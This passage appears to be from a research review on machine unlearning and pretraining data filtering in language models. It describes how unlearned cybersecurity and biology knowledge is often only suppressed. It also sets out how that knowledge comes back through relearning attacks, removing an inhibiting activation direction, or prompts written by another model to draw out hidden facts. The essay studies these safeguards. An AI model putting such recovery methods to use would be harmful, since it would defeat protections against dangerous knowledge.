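*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives more direct evidence from inside public models that had unlearned cybersecurity knowledge. It concludes that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge. The main figures here come from a Chinese news report, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). For the questions each model had answered correctly before unlearning, the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to the full text of each answer, instead of asking it for a letter from A to D. In 14 of 23 models, the right answer still ranked first for most of these questions. Some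 of the models scored close to 25 percent on the ordinary test, which is no better than guessing.

Shone and Dunlap found two ways that unlearning methods hide answers. Some methods turn any text about cybersecurity into a trigger that disrupts the model's calculation. The methods with the lowest scores on the ordinary test seem to work this way. With other methods, including gradient ascent, the right answer forms around the middle of the network and the model suppresses it shortly before the output.

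They found that two unlearning methods shifted the model's internal activity in a common direction whenever it read a cybersecurity question. Removing that direction raised the share of questions for which the model ranked the right answer first from between 32 and 47 percent to between 72 and 84 percent. A single direction can't contain the answers to hundreds of questions, so the answers must have been elsewhere in the model, behind a common barrier, as Qian and colleagues had proposed.

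In several models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning also brought back some answers. This is slightly weaker evidence that the knowledge survived unlearning, because the restored neurons could carry some of it from the original model. But a few dozen neurons probably couldn't hold much.

### Unlearning in layers

If one mechanism hides everything, several might be harder to undo. Qian and colleagues divide the forget set into parts, say A, B and C, and unlearn them in stages:

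| Stage | Unlearn | Protect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B, C and the retain set |
| 2 | A and B | C and the retain set |
| 3 | A, B and C | The retain set |

The first stage has to suppress A without affecting B or C, so it should produce an inhibitor for A alone. The second stage should produce one for A and B, and the third stage one for A, B and C. Retraining on B then weakens the second and third inhibitors but not the first, so C becomes accessible again while A stays hidden.

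The researchers first tried this on a very simple classifier that had to recognise clusters of points. After ordinary unlearning, relearning B raised its accuracy on A from 2 percent to 93 percent. After layered unlearning, relearning B raised it only to 30 percent. Some of the recovery probably had nothing to do with hidden knowledge, because the clusters often overlapped and learning about B could teach the classifier something about A. Recovery fell when the researchers moved the clusters apart.

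Language models followed the predicted pattern, at least with RMU. In a model with 7 billion weights, relearning B restored C but not A. The protection works mainly in one direction, so someone who has the facts in A can recover more than someone who has only those in C. It also depends on how the model is retrained. A stronger method improved recovery by an average of 5 percent for ordinary RMU, but by 10 percent for the parts layering was supposed to protect best.

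Layered unlearning makes suppression more robust but does not aim to remove the knowledge. If the explanation is right, A is still in the weights, suppressed by an inhibitor that retraining on B leaves intact. Deeb and Roger anticipated this weakness in their own test, writing that if a method hid each fact in a separate part of the model, retraining on some facts might not recover others that were still present. A low score after relearning is therefore weaker evidence of removal when the developer designed the method to pass this kind of test.

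### Changing the directions that retraining misses

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain why unlearning is fragile by examining the directions in which it changes a model's activity. When a model reads the forget set, its activity varies widely along a few dominant directions, which many texts share, and only slightly along many minor ones. The researchers measured how much of the change along each direction retraining reverses. For example, if activity along one direction was 10 before unlearning, 2 after it and 9.2 after retraining, retraining reversed 7.2 of the 8 units of change, or 90 percent.

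They found that unlearning mostly changes the dominant directions, and that retraining often reverses more than 90 percent of that change. A simplified theory predicts this. After T steps of retraining, the share of the change that has been reversed along direction k is about

1 − exp(−cσₖ²T)

where σₖ² is how much the activity varies along that direction and c is a constant. Suppose one direction has 100 times the variance of another. By the time retraining has reversed 95 percent of the change along the first, it will have reversed only 3 percent along the second.

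Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant directions from the activity before calculating the unlearning loss, which pushes the changes into the minor directions. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on cybersecurity questions from WMDP, in percent. "MLP Breaking" makes the output of the MLP layers on forget-set text as unrelated as possible to their original output. CIR is an earlier technique that removes common directions from each weight update.

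| Method | MMLU | Forget set after unlearning | Forget set after relearning test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1 | 57.6 | – |
| RMU | 52.8 | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| RMU + MCU | 49.3 | 28.8 | 53.9 |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8 | 27.3 | 55.8 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 65.0 | 20.2 | 37.2 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.7 | 25.9 | 31.6 |

The last combination did very well. After the relearning test, it scored only 6.6 points above guessing, and its MMLU score had hardly changed. On biology questions it scored 26.4 percent after relearning, which is close to guessing. But CIR accounts for 18.6 of the 24.2 points of improvement from the basic version of MLP Breaking to the full combination. MCU added little to RMU on its own.

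It is harder to say whether these facts are gone. According to the formula, enough retraining would reverse a change along any direction that varies at all, so the method might only slow recovery. Xiao and colleagues argue that even unlimited retraining wouldn't reliably rebuild the minor directions, because the corrections for different texts cancel out. If so, the information in those directions would count as lost by this test.

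MCU may also harm arithmetic in ways the study's measurements could miss. When Merullo and colleagues deleted directions that ordinary text seldom uses, OLMo-2 lost rare facts and much of its ability to do arithmetic. MCU's minor directions come from forget-set text instead, so they may not be the same ones. But the MCU study measured general ability only with MMLU and the prediction of Wikipedia text, which would not clearly show whether the model had become worse at long calculations.

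### Microsoft's stress tests

Retraining requires access to the weights, which users of a chatbot don't have. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues studied what comes back when people only change the questions. They fine-tuned a model with 3 billion weights on biographies of 200 invented authors, then made it unlearn two of them with each of four methods, including RMU. Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* drew attention to the study in November 2026.

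On ordinary questions, several of the methods scored above 0.91 out of 1 on a measure of how closely a model resembles one that never learned the unwanted facts. The researchers then had a second language model write prompts designed to draw the facts out, and rewrite those that failed. A third model judged how much of the correct answer each reply revealed.

The leak scored more than 0.2 in 84.3 percent of replies for the worst of the four methods and 72.8 percent for the best. A reply could pass that mark by revealing only part of an answer, so these percentages are not the share of facts that came back.

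Before unlearning, 87.5 percent of the model's replies counted as leaks, so the four methods reduced leaks by only 3.2 to 14.7 percentage points. A model never trained on text about the two authors would probably also score above zero, because a multiple-choice question contains the right answer and a half-finished sentence can suggest one. Without that model's score, it is hard to say how much of the 84.3 percent leak rate comes from knowledge in the weights.

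The judge is another source of uncertainty, since the researchers agreed with its verdict on seven of the ten replies they checked by hand. All the results also come from 40 questions about two authors. Asking the questions plainly in seven other languages revealed little, with measured leakage of 2.95 percent.

The two results don't necessarily conflict, even though these facts, like the birthdays, came from fine-tuning. Gradient difference, which worked on the birthdays, wasn't among the four methods, and RMU failed in Deeb and Roger's experiment too. Unlike random birthdays, the facts in a biography are also related, so knowing an author's birthplace, for example, may help a model guess where their novels are set.

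### Could the tests be wrong?

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) argues that many recovery tests put new information into the model, so a correct answer afterwards may come from the test rather than from knowledge left in the weights after unlearning. Retraining the model on a sample of the forget set can do this if the facts in the sample are related to the facts being tested, and so can a prompt that contains hints.

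The objection is strongest against the stress tests that use prompts. It is much weaker against Deeb and Roger, who chose facts where knowing some doesn't help a model guess the others, and checked that a model that didn't know the birthdays couldn't learn them from the retraining. Shone and Dunlap removed a direction from a model's activity, which adds no facts. These two kinds of evidence have different weaknesses, and both indicate that most of the knowledge from pretraining stays in the weights.

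It is probably harder to rule out the opposite error, which is to conclude that knowledge is gone when it remains. *Suppression is not Deletion* describes tests on language models for programming that had unlearned outdated functions in software libraries. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, could still tell the outdated functions from the current ones. But probes can also miss knowledge that remains. Deeb and Roger note that probes find little in models treated with the unlearning method RMU, although careful prompting can still get those models to answer. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) concludes that no standard test reliably distinguishes suppression from real forgetting.

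### Recovery and the separation of facts from skills

Experiments in which facts come back show that particular methods left the facts in place, but not that the facts are too entangled with the model's skills to remove. The internal evidence supports the simpler explanation that blocking access to the facts was enough to lower the loss. Training stops making large changes once the loss is low, even if the facts are still there.

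Recovery does undermine the evidence that reasoning survives without the facts a model was trained to forget. Many studies report that a model forgot its forget set and reasoned as well as before. But if retraining can bring such a model back to 88 percent of its original accuracy, it still had most of the facts when the researchers tested its reasoning. The tests therefore can't show how well it would have reasoned without them, just as H.M.'s case can't show how well he would have managed without what he had learned at school, which he kept.

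Suppression is also a kind of separation, because a model can lose access to some facts and keep its skills. An unlearned model can block answers about one subject and discuss others normally. That may be enough for a developer who keeps the weights private. Deeb and Roger accept that safety may only require making information hard to reach, though they think removal offers a better guarantee. Suppression is much less useful if the developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then retrain the model.

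### The price of forgetting in a tangled network

Entanglement may still make unlearning harder, and Wybitul and colleagues tested this by building models whose entanglement they could control. They trained six small models of 254 million weights each on English Wikipedia. In every layer, they set aside one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. Under their method, biology articles changed only the weights of those heads and neurons, which were switched off for a tenth of the other articles. They used this method for a different share of each model's training, from none to all of it. The larger the share, the more the model's internal activity for biology differed from its activity for other subjects.

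The researchers then applied three unlearning methods to every model, without using information about where the biology knowledge was stored. They compared the damage to other subjects when loss on biology articles had risen by the same amount. With a version of gradient difference, the most disentangled models had about a quarter as much damage as the ordinary model. The ratio was the same with RMU, but RMU did so little damage in these models that the absolute difference was tiny. With the third method, which pushes the weights away from their original values, the ordinary model had only 1.3 times as much damage, a difference within the margin of error.

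The data and the unlearning methods were the same for all six models, so the difference must come from the models. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training may have changed properties besides entanglement. Medicine, chemistry and earth science, the subjects closest to biology, suffered more than distant ones. A developer who wants a model to forget dangerous biology but still help doctors would care most about those subjects.

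The experiment didn't establish whether the forgetting was permanent, because the increase in loss it measured could come from suppressing knowledge as easily as from removing it. It also separated one subject from others. Since an article about biology contains both facts and ways of reasoning about living things, a network trained to keep biology separate might lose both together.

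## Can a skill be removed while the facts stay?

Most of the evidence so far comes from attempts to remove facts from a model and see whether its skills remain. A double dissociation also requires showing that a model can lose a skill and keep its facts. Mathematics is the skill researchers have tried hardest to remove.

### Deleting the weights for mathematics

Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Math Neurosurgery*, scored every weight in a model's attention and MLP layers by how much it contributes when the model reads mathematics problems. The score for the weight that connects input j to neuron i is

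Sᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖

Here Wᵢⱼ is the weight and ‖Xⱼ‖ measures how active the input is across the text. A weight of 0.2 on an input with activity 30 scores 6, while a weight of 2 on an input with activity 1 scores 2, so a small weight can matter more than a large one.

Many of the highest-scoring weights are important for any kind of text. When the researchers set all the highest-scoring weights to zero, the models lost their other abilities along with mathematics. The researchers' own method, MathNeuro, therefore also lists the weights that are important for reading comprehension or MMLU questions, and deletes only the mathematics weights that are not on this second list.

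The weights chosen for deletion made up between 1.5 and 1.8 percent of all weights in Llama 3.2 1B. Without them, the model could solve almost none of the school word problems in GSM8K. Its scores on reading comprehension and MMLU fell about as much as they did after deleting the same number of weights at random. Four other models, with up to 8 billion weights, showed a similar pattern. The deletions also destroyed performance on three mathematics tests that weren't used to choose the weights, but left performance on five tests of general language and everyday reasoning mostly intact.

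Multiplying the chosen weights by a number slightly above 1, instead of deleting them, raised GSM8K scores by 4 to 17 percent, which makes it more likely that these weights contribute to mathematics. In Llama 3.2 1B they were spread almost evenly across the layers, so the skill was separable even though it was not confined to particular layers. Plaut's network similarly produced a double dissociation without having separate modules.

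It is less clear what the models lost. GSM8K requires written working in several connected steps, and this working became incoherent after the deletion. Most of the other tests are multiple choice, so a model that could no longer write connected steps might get similar scores, although the few sample answers to other questions stayed coherent. The models might also have lost sums they had memorised. Putting a table of sums in the prompt would help to distinguish these possibilities, as it would for the model that miscounted the sheep. The results also slightly overstate how well the method works, because the researchers tried eight cut-offs for the lists and reported the best one.

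The curvature edit weakened recall and spared logical reasoning, whereas MathNeuro damaged mathematics in different models. Because the skills and models differ, the two results don't amount to a double dissociation. That would require a second edit to one of MathNeuro's models that removed facts and left mathematics intact.

### Creativity and exam questions

Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026), in *CreativityNeuro*, used the same score to look for weights involved in creativity. There is no standard collection of creative problems, so they compared pairs of instructions such as "Surprise me" and "Be precise". They amplified the weights that were important only for the creative instructions. All six models got better at listing words with meanings as unrelated as possible. Human judges also rated the unusual uses that the models suggested for everyday objects as more original but less useful.

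The models' accuracy on MMLU fell by 3.13 percentage points on average. To see whether they could prevent this, Schapiro and colleagues added 20 MMLU questions to the material they were protecting, which roughly halved the number of amplified weights. MMLU accuracy fell by another 0.71 points, while the models did slightly better on the word test. Accuracy should have recovered if creativity and factual questions depended on separate weights, so the researchers conclude that the two are not separable in the weights.

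The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. Twenty questions are a small sample of an exam that covers dozens of subjects, whereas MathNeuro used 500 examples in its main experiments. Two abilities that share individual weights can also depend on different directions, as in the algebra of two facts in one table. A method that scores weights one at a time would miss this. Schapiro and colleagues leave open whether the scoring method created the apparent entanglement.

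The exam scores might have fallen without any loss of facts. Creativity is partly a tendency to give surprising answers, and a model with a stronger tendency to do so may pick a surprising option even when it knows the right one.

### Blocking a skill as the model runs

*Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (Li, Sun and Weng, 2025) reports the best scores for removing a skill while sparing everything else. Neither of its two methods changes the model's weights.

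Neuron Adjust changes the activity of individual neurons while the model is answering. It uses one bell curve to describe each neuron's activity on the unwanted skill and another for the skill to keep. Suppose a neuron averages 4 on mathematics, the unwanted skill, with a standard deviation of 1, and averages 1 on programming, the skill to keep, with a standard deviation of 0.5. An activity of 5 fits the mathematics curve much better, and is one standard deviation above its mean. The method finds the matching point on the programming curve, 1.5, and reflects it across that curve's mean, so the activity becomes 0.5.

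Key Space Detection uses all the neurons in an MLP layer together. It records each neuron's average activity μ and standard deviation σ on the unwanted skill, then defines a many-dimensional box that spans μ − ασ to μ + ασ for every neuron. In the last layer of Llama 3 8B, a box with α between 15 and 20 contained nearly all the mathematics problems and none of the programming ones. If a new question falls inside the box, a program discards the model's answer and outputs "Your query is not valid."

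The researchers tested these methods on mathematics, Python programming and reading in seven languages. In most cases, Key Space Detection lowered the score on the unwanted skill by more than 80 percent and other scores by less than 10 percent. But the model can still do the mathematics, because its weights are unchanged. The method is a filter that recognises a type of question and refuses it. Its success shows that mathematics and programming problems produce different activity in the model, but that difference may reflect little more than how the questions look. A long task that needs some arithmetic halfway through might never trigger the filter.

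Removing one skill sometimes damages another. Neuron Adjust could suppress English, Spanish or Hindi without much effect on the other languages, but suppressing German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic also damaged at least one other language. An older method that deletes whole neurons could remove mathematics and keep programming. But when Li and colleagues used it to remove programming and keep mathematics, the model produced nonsense, even when they deleted only 0.01 percent of the neurons. They suggest that the two skills share neurons. MathNeuro may have avoided this problem partly because it deletes individual weights rather than whole neurons.

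### The wrapper

Developers usually change what a model does by fine-tuning it. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied how this affects an ability the model already has. They used procedures simple enough to define exactly, so they knew what to look for. In some experiments they wrote a counting program directly into a transformer's weights, and in others they trained a small transformer to count letters in strings generated by an artificial grammar.

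In the main experiment, the researchers took a model that had learned to count mostly the letter "a" and fine-tuned it to count the letter "b". In some versions of the fine-tuning data, every string contained exactly one more "b" than "a", so the model could get the right answer by counting each "a", as before, and adding 1. A model that does this still runs the old procedure, even though its outputs make it seem to have replaced one skill with another. Fine-tuning has only added a small correction to the procedure's result, which the researchers call a wrapper.

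Several tests supported this explanation. When the researchers deleted between 5 and 15 well-chosen neurons, the model got better at counting "a" again and worse at counting "b". Deleting neurons can't teach a model to count, so this is strong evidence. A simple classifier could also read the number of "a"s from the model's internal activity. Retraining on the original task restored the skill within 100 to 1,000 steps in models that had seen "b" fairly often in pretraining, and in about 3,000 steps in models that had rarely seen it. A comparison model needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate (larger changes to the weights at each step).

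Jain and colleagues then ran an experiment closer to ordinary language, training small models to write children's stories with requested features, such as a plot twist. They fine-tuned these models in several ways to stop writing twists. When they retrained them to write twists again, the loss quickly fell to a level that models pretrained on stories without twists never reached.

The stories themselves are weaker evidence. After 30 steps of retraining, an automatic classifier found twists in 44 to 88 percent of the fine-tuned models' stories, compared with 31 percent for a model that had never seen twists in pretraining. But several of the fine-tuned models were still writing plenty of twists before the retraining. Two others had fallen to 12 percent, the same starting point as the model that had never seen twists, so they are the fairest comparison. They reached 44 and 56 percent. Nearly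 all the reported percentages are close to multiples of 1/16, so each may come from only 16 stories.

The wrapper also results from gentle fine-tuning. Jain and colleagues used a tenth or a hundredth of the pretraining learning rate, and the higher rate sometimes changed the original ability itself. Stronger training might therefore remove a skill, but it would also put the model's knowledge and other skills at greater risk.

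Later work has mostly found the same pattern. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists a "suppressed but recoverable skill" as the characteristic failure of unlearning for safety. Facts that seemed unlearned also often turned out to be intact but blocked. MathNeuro could be an exception, because it deletes weights instead of training new behaviour on top of them. But its main experiments did not include a relearning test, and a model with 98 percent of its weights left might relearn mathematics quickly.

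### Explaining without applying

Some undamaged models know the facts about a method but lack the skill to use it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* gives the example of GPT-4o, which correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to complete a poem in that scheme, and then recognised that its own words didn't rhyme. The study tested concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. When models had defined a concept correctly, they still failed 40 percent of the time to produce an example of it, and just as often to edit an example as asked. They were wrong on about 27 percent of yes/no questions about whether something was an example, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

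*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) reports that models gave textbook explanations of how to compare decimals but could not compare them reliably. Claude Sonnet 4 correctly compared 9.90 and 9.11 as an example in its explanation.

The problem persists in some newer models, though it seems to shrink as models improve. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tested models on problems about sellers competing for position in a market. GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy about 30 percent of the time but carried one out in only 1 of 135 cases. GPT-5-mini carried one out in 7 to 26 percent of cases, depending on the conditions.

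In one condition, GPT-5-mini described and carried out correct strategies equally often, at 25.9 percent. The study reports this as closing the gap, but its table still lists a gap of 14.8 percent for that condition. Most likely, the model sometimes described a correct strategy without following it, and about as often followed one it hadn't described.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) measured a related gap in stronger models, between judging whether an answer is acceptable and listing the acceptable answers. On the simplest problems, listing was only 8 points behind judging for Claude Opus 4.8, but 26 points behind for GPT-5.1. Both models had large gaps on programming problems. The researchers tested the models with reasoning switched off, and they don't claim that the gap would remain with it on.

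These results look as if a skill was lost while the facts stayed, but they are weaker evidence than successfully deleting a skill and leaving the facts intact would be. The networks may never have had many of these skills. Applying a method also usually takes more steps than stating it, so a single system that handled both facts and skills and made occasional errors would show the same gap between stating and applying.

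The skill may also be present but unused. *Agentic Large Language Models* distinguishes three explanations for a gap between knowing and doing: the model lacks the capacity, it has the capacity but doesn't use it without prompting, or it represents the right information but that information doesn't affect its choice of action. Only the first would mean the skill is missing. The book proposes changing a model's internal representations during a task to see whether its actions change.

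*From Execution to Capability* (2026) gives a clearer case of missing capacity. A model with 27 billion weights did better when its prompt included written procedures, but a model with 9 billion weights could not reliably follow them. The researchers then had the larger model solve problems using the procedures and trained the smaller one on the solutions. The smaller model improved even without procedures in its prompt, and it improved more than a comparison model trained on solutions produced without the procedures. It had gained an ability from practice that it could not get from instructions, as one would expect if Ryle was right about the chess player.

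Another approach is to train models to carry out instructions. *Think with Skills* (2026) describes training in which a model first converts expert guidance into a plan for the task at hand, with the operations, their order and the conditions for each. Researchers were still working on this in November 2026, which suggests that having a written procedure still doesn't ensure that a model can follow it.

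### Is knowing Python a skill?

Some AI safety researchers argue that the methods for removing facts should also work on most skills, because skills depend on information. To write Python, a model has to know Python's syntax, such as the colon that follows a condition. To write a function that calls itself, it has to know certain patterns, unless it can work them out from scratch. A developer could try to make the model unlearn the syntax and the patterns in the same way as other facts.

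Others reply that models seem to use different circuits for arbitrary facts and for skills, so unlearning may work differently for each. On this view, skills could even be easier to remove precisely. Researchers have sometimes understood the circuit behind a skill and edited it directly, but they have had much less success understanding how networks store large collections of unrelated facts.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that the model Pythia 2.8B uses five MLP layers, with about 50,000 neurons, to look up the sports of 1,500 athletes, but could not fully explain how those layers do it. The team explains why such facts might be hard to understand. Knowing LeBron James's basketball team is little help in working out Donovan Mitchell's, so a network that memorises these facts has no general rule for researchers to discover. When a network learns a skill, however, what it learns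 from old cases helps with new ones, and its intermediate steps may mean something to a person.

The team also describes a middle category, "memorisation with rules of thumb". Adding "s" gives the plural of most English nouns, but a model has to memorise exceptions such as "children". Arithmetic in language models may belong here too, given the many narrow rules that Nikankin and colleagues found. The reply is therefore more convincing for random facts and general procedures than for the many skills that fall in between. A skill that is hard to understand also isn't necessarily hard to remove, since a developer can delete something without knowing how it works.

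For Python, both sides may be partly right. If a developer removed a model's knowledge of Python syntax and the model could no longer write programs, testing it with a Python manual in the prompt would help show whether it had lost only facts or the skill of programming as well. Losing only the facts might stop the model from writing Python on its own, but it would offer little protection if anyone could supply the manual. Removing patterns such as recursion may also become less effective as models get better at working things out for themselves.

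### Removing a tendency

Developers often want to change a tendency, such as using toxic language, rather than remove a fact or a skill. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, compared reducing toxicity with removing dangerous knowledge in four models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They developed a version of the unlearning method RMU for knowledge, but the same training objective reduced toxicity by only 2 to 3 percent.

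They got better results, a reduction of 6 to 24 percent, by working on nine layers at once. At each layer they found the direction that best separated the model's activity on toxic text from its activity on other text. They then trained the model to reduce

L_forget = Σᵢ (hᵢ · dᵢ)²

where hᵢ is the activity at layer i at the end of a toxic passage and dᵢ is that layer's toxicity direction. The loss is zero when the activity has no component along any of these directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions at different layers usually had a cosine similarity below 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of more than 60 degrees, so a single direction could not have represented toxicity throughout the model.

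Atil and colleagues conclude that different kinds of unlearning need different objectives, but part of the improvement may come from changing more layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, changing one or two layers had almost no effect on toxicity, while changing three or more usually had a larger effect. The experiment shows that their objective for knowledge works badly on toxicity, but it doesn't show that an objective spread over many layers would work badly on knowledge.

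The earlier research they describe gives another reason to treat propensities separately. Later training largely preserves where a model stores facts, but substantially changes the directions involved in refusing requests. Training a model to prefer inoffensive answers can also make it less toxic while leaving the components that promote toxic language in place, because its activity now bypasses them. This bypass resembles a wrapper, but for a propensity it may be closer to what a developer wants. For example, a model that helps moderators has to recognise an insult and explain why it is offensive, which it can do without insulting anyone.

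## What happens if the facts are never learned?

Most unlearning methods fail to remove much of the unwanted knowledge from the weights. Data filtering instead leaves chosen material out of pretraining, so the model never learns it. In principle, this meets Deeb and Roger's strict definition of removal, because a model trained without any document that stated or implied a fact would have no information about it in its weights.

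Filtering also allows a fairer test of skill, because a model trained on filtered data lacks facts that most models still have after unlearning. But filters miss some documents they should remove and discard many harmless ones, and developers have to decide what to leave out before training begins.

### Pretraining without dual-use biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights on text without dual-use biology (biology with both beneficial and dangerous uses). They first checked each pretraining document for terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92 percent of the pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking. They then used a small classifier to choose which of the remaining documents to discard. Filtering took less than 1 percent as much computing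 as training.

All the models trained on 550 billion tokens, which are short pieces of text. One model saw unfiltered text. For another, the researchers removed every document that the word list caught, without using the classifier. This removed 8.4 percent of documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9.4 percent in a shorter final phase. A third model had the same main phase, but in the final phase the researchers used the classifier to restore about half of the caught documents.

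O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on the biology questions in WMDP, the benchmark of knowledge related to weapons. Always picking the longest answer gets 46 percent of these questions right, compared with 25 percent for blind guessing, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, the models rated each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models scored at about chance on the second version. On the first, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's activity on unwanted text. The filters did no apparent harm to common sense, reading comprehension or general knowledge outside biology.

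The filtered models also resisted retraining on relevant scientific text for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. A second retraining test is better evidence of what the weights contained. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on unrelated Wikipedia articles, the filtered models' scores didn't change, but the models treated with circuit breaking quickly regained their scores, so those models' weights must still have contained the facts.

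When the University of Oxford (2025) announced the study, its co-author Stephen Casper said the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts", which is too strong. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps of further training isn't very much, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more. They think good training text may be harder to get than computing power. Creating the WMDP questions and datasets cost more than $200,000, and genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

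They also added deliberately false biology to the training data, expecting it to make the models even more ignorant, but it often raised the filtered models' WMDP scores. False statements can't teach correct facts, so the models had probably become familiar enough with the subject to guess better. Better guessing may also explain some of the improvement researchers see after retraining.

### The same models with the book open

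O'Brien and colleagues then tested whether the filtered models could use the missing facts when given them. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions about 1,000 abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be answerable from memory by an expert, hard for a non-expert without the abstract, and trivial for anyone who had it. The filtered models did worse than the unfiltered one without the abstracts, but all the models did well when the abstracts were in the prompt.

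These models come close to having knowing-how without knowing-that. They succeeded when the prompt supplied the facts but failed on the same questions when they had to supply the facts themselves. They had never learned the facts, whereas the unlearned models had only lost access to them.

However, the skill that survived, finding an answer in a short passage, is a basic one that the models could have learned from millions of documents on other subjects. The test can't show whether they could do what a biologist does, such as noticing a flaw in an experiment or working out why a procedure failed. The discarded documents may have taught such skills along with the facts, and a model that lost those skills could still pass. The prompt also always contained the right abstract, so the models never had to work out what to look up.

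With circuit breaking added, the filtered models failed the questions even when given the abstract, although they did about as well as before on general tests. Circuit breaking disrupts a model's processing of text about the subject, including the abstract. Filtering had kept the models from learning the facts, and circuit breaking then kept them from using those facts when someone supplied them. It blocked this ability without removing it, because the models could answer the open-book questions again after fine-tuning on the subject. The two results aren't a double dissociation, since circuit breaking alone also lowers closed-book scores.

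### Precise knowledge and general tendencies

Filtering seems to work less well on behavioural tendencies than on factual knowledge. Other researchers had trained models on text without toxic or other harmful material, and some of these models were easier to provoke into harmful answers than unfiltered ones, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues examined versions of one such model and found that it didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models, and that examples in the prompt could bring out the unwanted behaviour.

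They conjecture that the difference lies in how precise the missing material is. A scientific fact is precise and comes from a few documents, so a model that never sees them can't learn it. A propensity such as using toxic language doesn't require precise knowledge, because a model can put an insult together from ordinary words. The model may even need to have seen insults to recognise what it should avoid.

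The evidence for this is indirect, because the experiments on biology and toxicity used different models, data and tests. It does fit a later result. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models without medical text and then taught them to refuse medical questions. Their most thoroughly filtered model refused these questions twice as often as an unfiltered model with the same refusal training, and didn't become noticeably more likely to refuse ordinary requests. Rathi and Radford suggest that the filtered model only had to distinguish unfamiliar words from familiar ones. That wouldn't work for toxicity, because toxic text consists largely of familiar words.

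The conjecture doesn't cover skills, which could be easy or hard to prevent by filtering. Ruis and colleagues found that many different documents contribute to a model's ability to do simple mathematics. A filter would have to discard a lot of text to prevent a skill like that, as it would for a propensity. A skill that depends on rare, specific information should be easier to prevent.

### Removing medicine word by word

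Rathi and Radford wanted their models to know biology but not medicine. This is harder than removing an isolated subject, because the two overlap and often appear in the same document. Discarding whole documents also removes harmless text, but keeping them leaves in fragments from which a model can learn medicine. GPT-2, for example, learned some French from phrases scattered through English web pages.

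They therefore filtered individual tokens. To find the medical ones, they used a tool that breaks a language model's activity down into thousands of recognisable features, about 600 of which concerned medicine. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it activated one and was next to a token already marked. They then trained a small classifier on these labels and used it to mark the whole pretraining set.

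One version of the method, loss masking, lets the model read the medical tokens but doesn't train it to predict them. Feldman and colleagues treated marked facts the same way when training their lookup models. The stricter version, removal, also replaces each medical token with a blank, so the model can't read it either.

The researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and measured the effect as a compute slowdown:

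slowdown = C_filtered / C_ordinary

The largest models trained with document filtering needed about 30 times as much computing as unfiltered models to predict medical text equally well. With token removal, they needed more than 7,000 times as much.

Loss falls slowly as computing increases, so a moderate difference in loss corresponds to a huge difference in computing. A slowdown of 7,000 therefore doesn't mean that the model has 7,000 times less knowledge. If every tenfold increase in computing cut the loss by 10 percent, for instance, a slowdown of 7,000 would mean a loss about 50 percent higher, and a slowdown of 30 would mean one about 17 percent higher.

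Other tests confirmed that the filtered models knew little medicine. They scored near chance on questions from two sets of medical exams. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no effect on other sciences or the humanities. When a token-filtered model answered health questions in its own words, a judging model rated its answers at least ten times lower for correctness. One filtered model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

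These were all closed-book tests, so they show more about medical knowledge than medical skill. An exam question that describes a patient requires both facts about diseases and the ability to weigh symptoms against each other, so a model that lacked only the facts would fail it. Rathi and Radford acknowledge a related limitation of their method, which is that their classifier identifies tokens about medicine, and these may not be the tokens that make a model better at medicine.

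Both kinds of filtering had larger effects in larger models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports the same trend in models with 50 million to 5 billion weights and offers an explanation. When a small model gets better at predicting text on some subject, most of the improvement comes from learning general features of language, which it can learn from any text. More of a large model's improvement comes from learning the subject itself, so it loses more when text on that subject is missing.

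### Protein models without viruses

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere have tested filtering on a different kind of model, the protein language model. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, and the model learns to fill in hidden letters. Researchers can use what it has learned to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 3 billion weights on a large public collection of proteins. Their widest filter left out all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8 percent of the entries.

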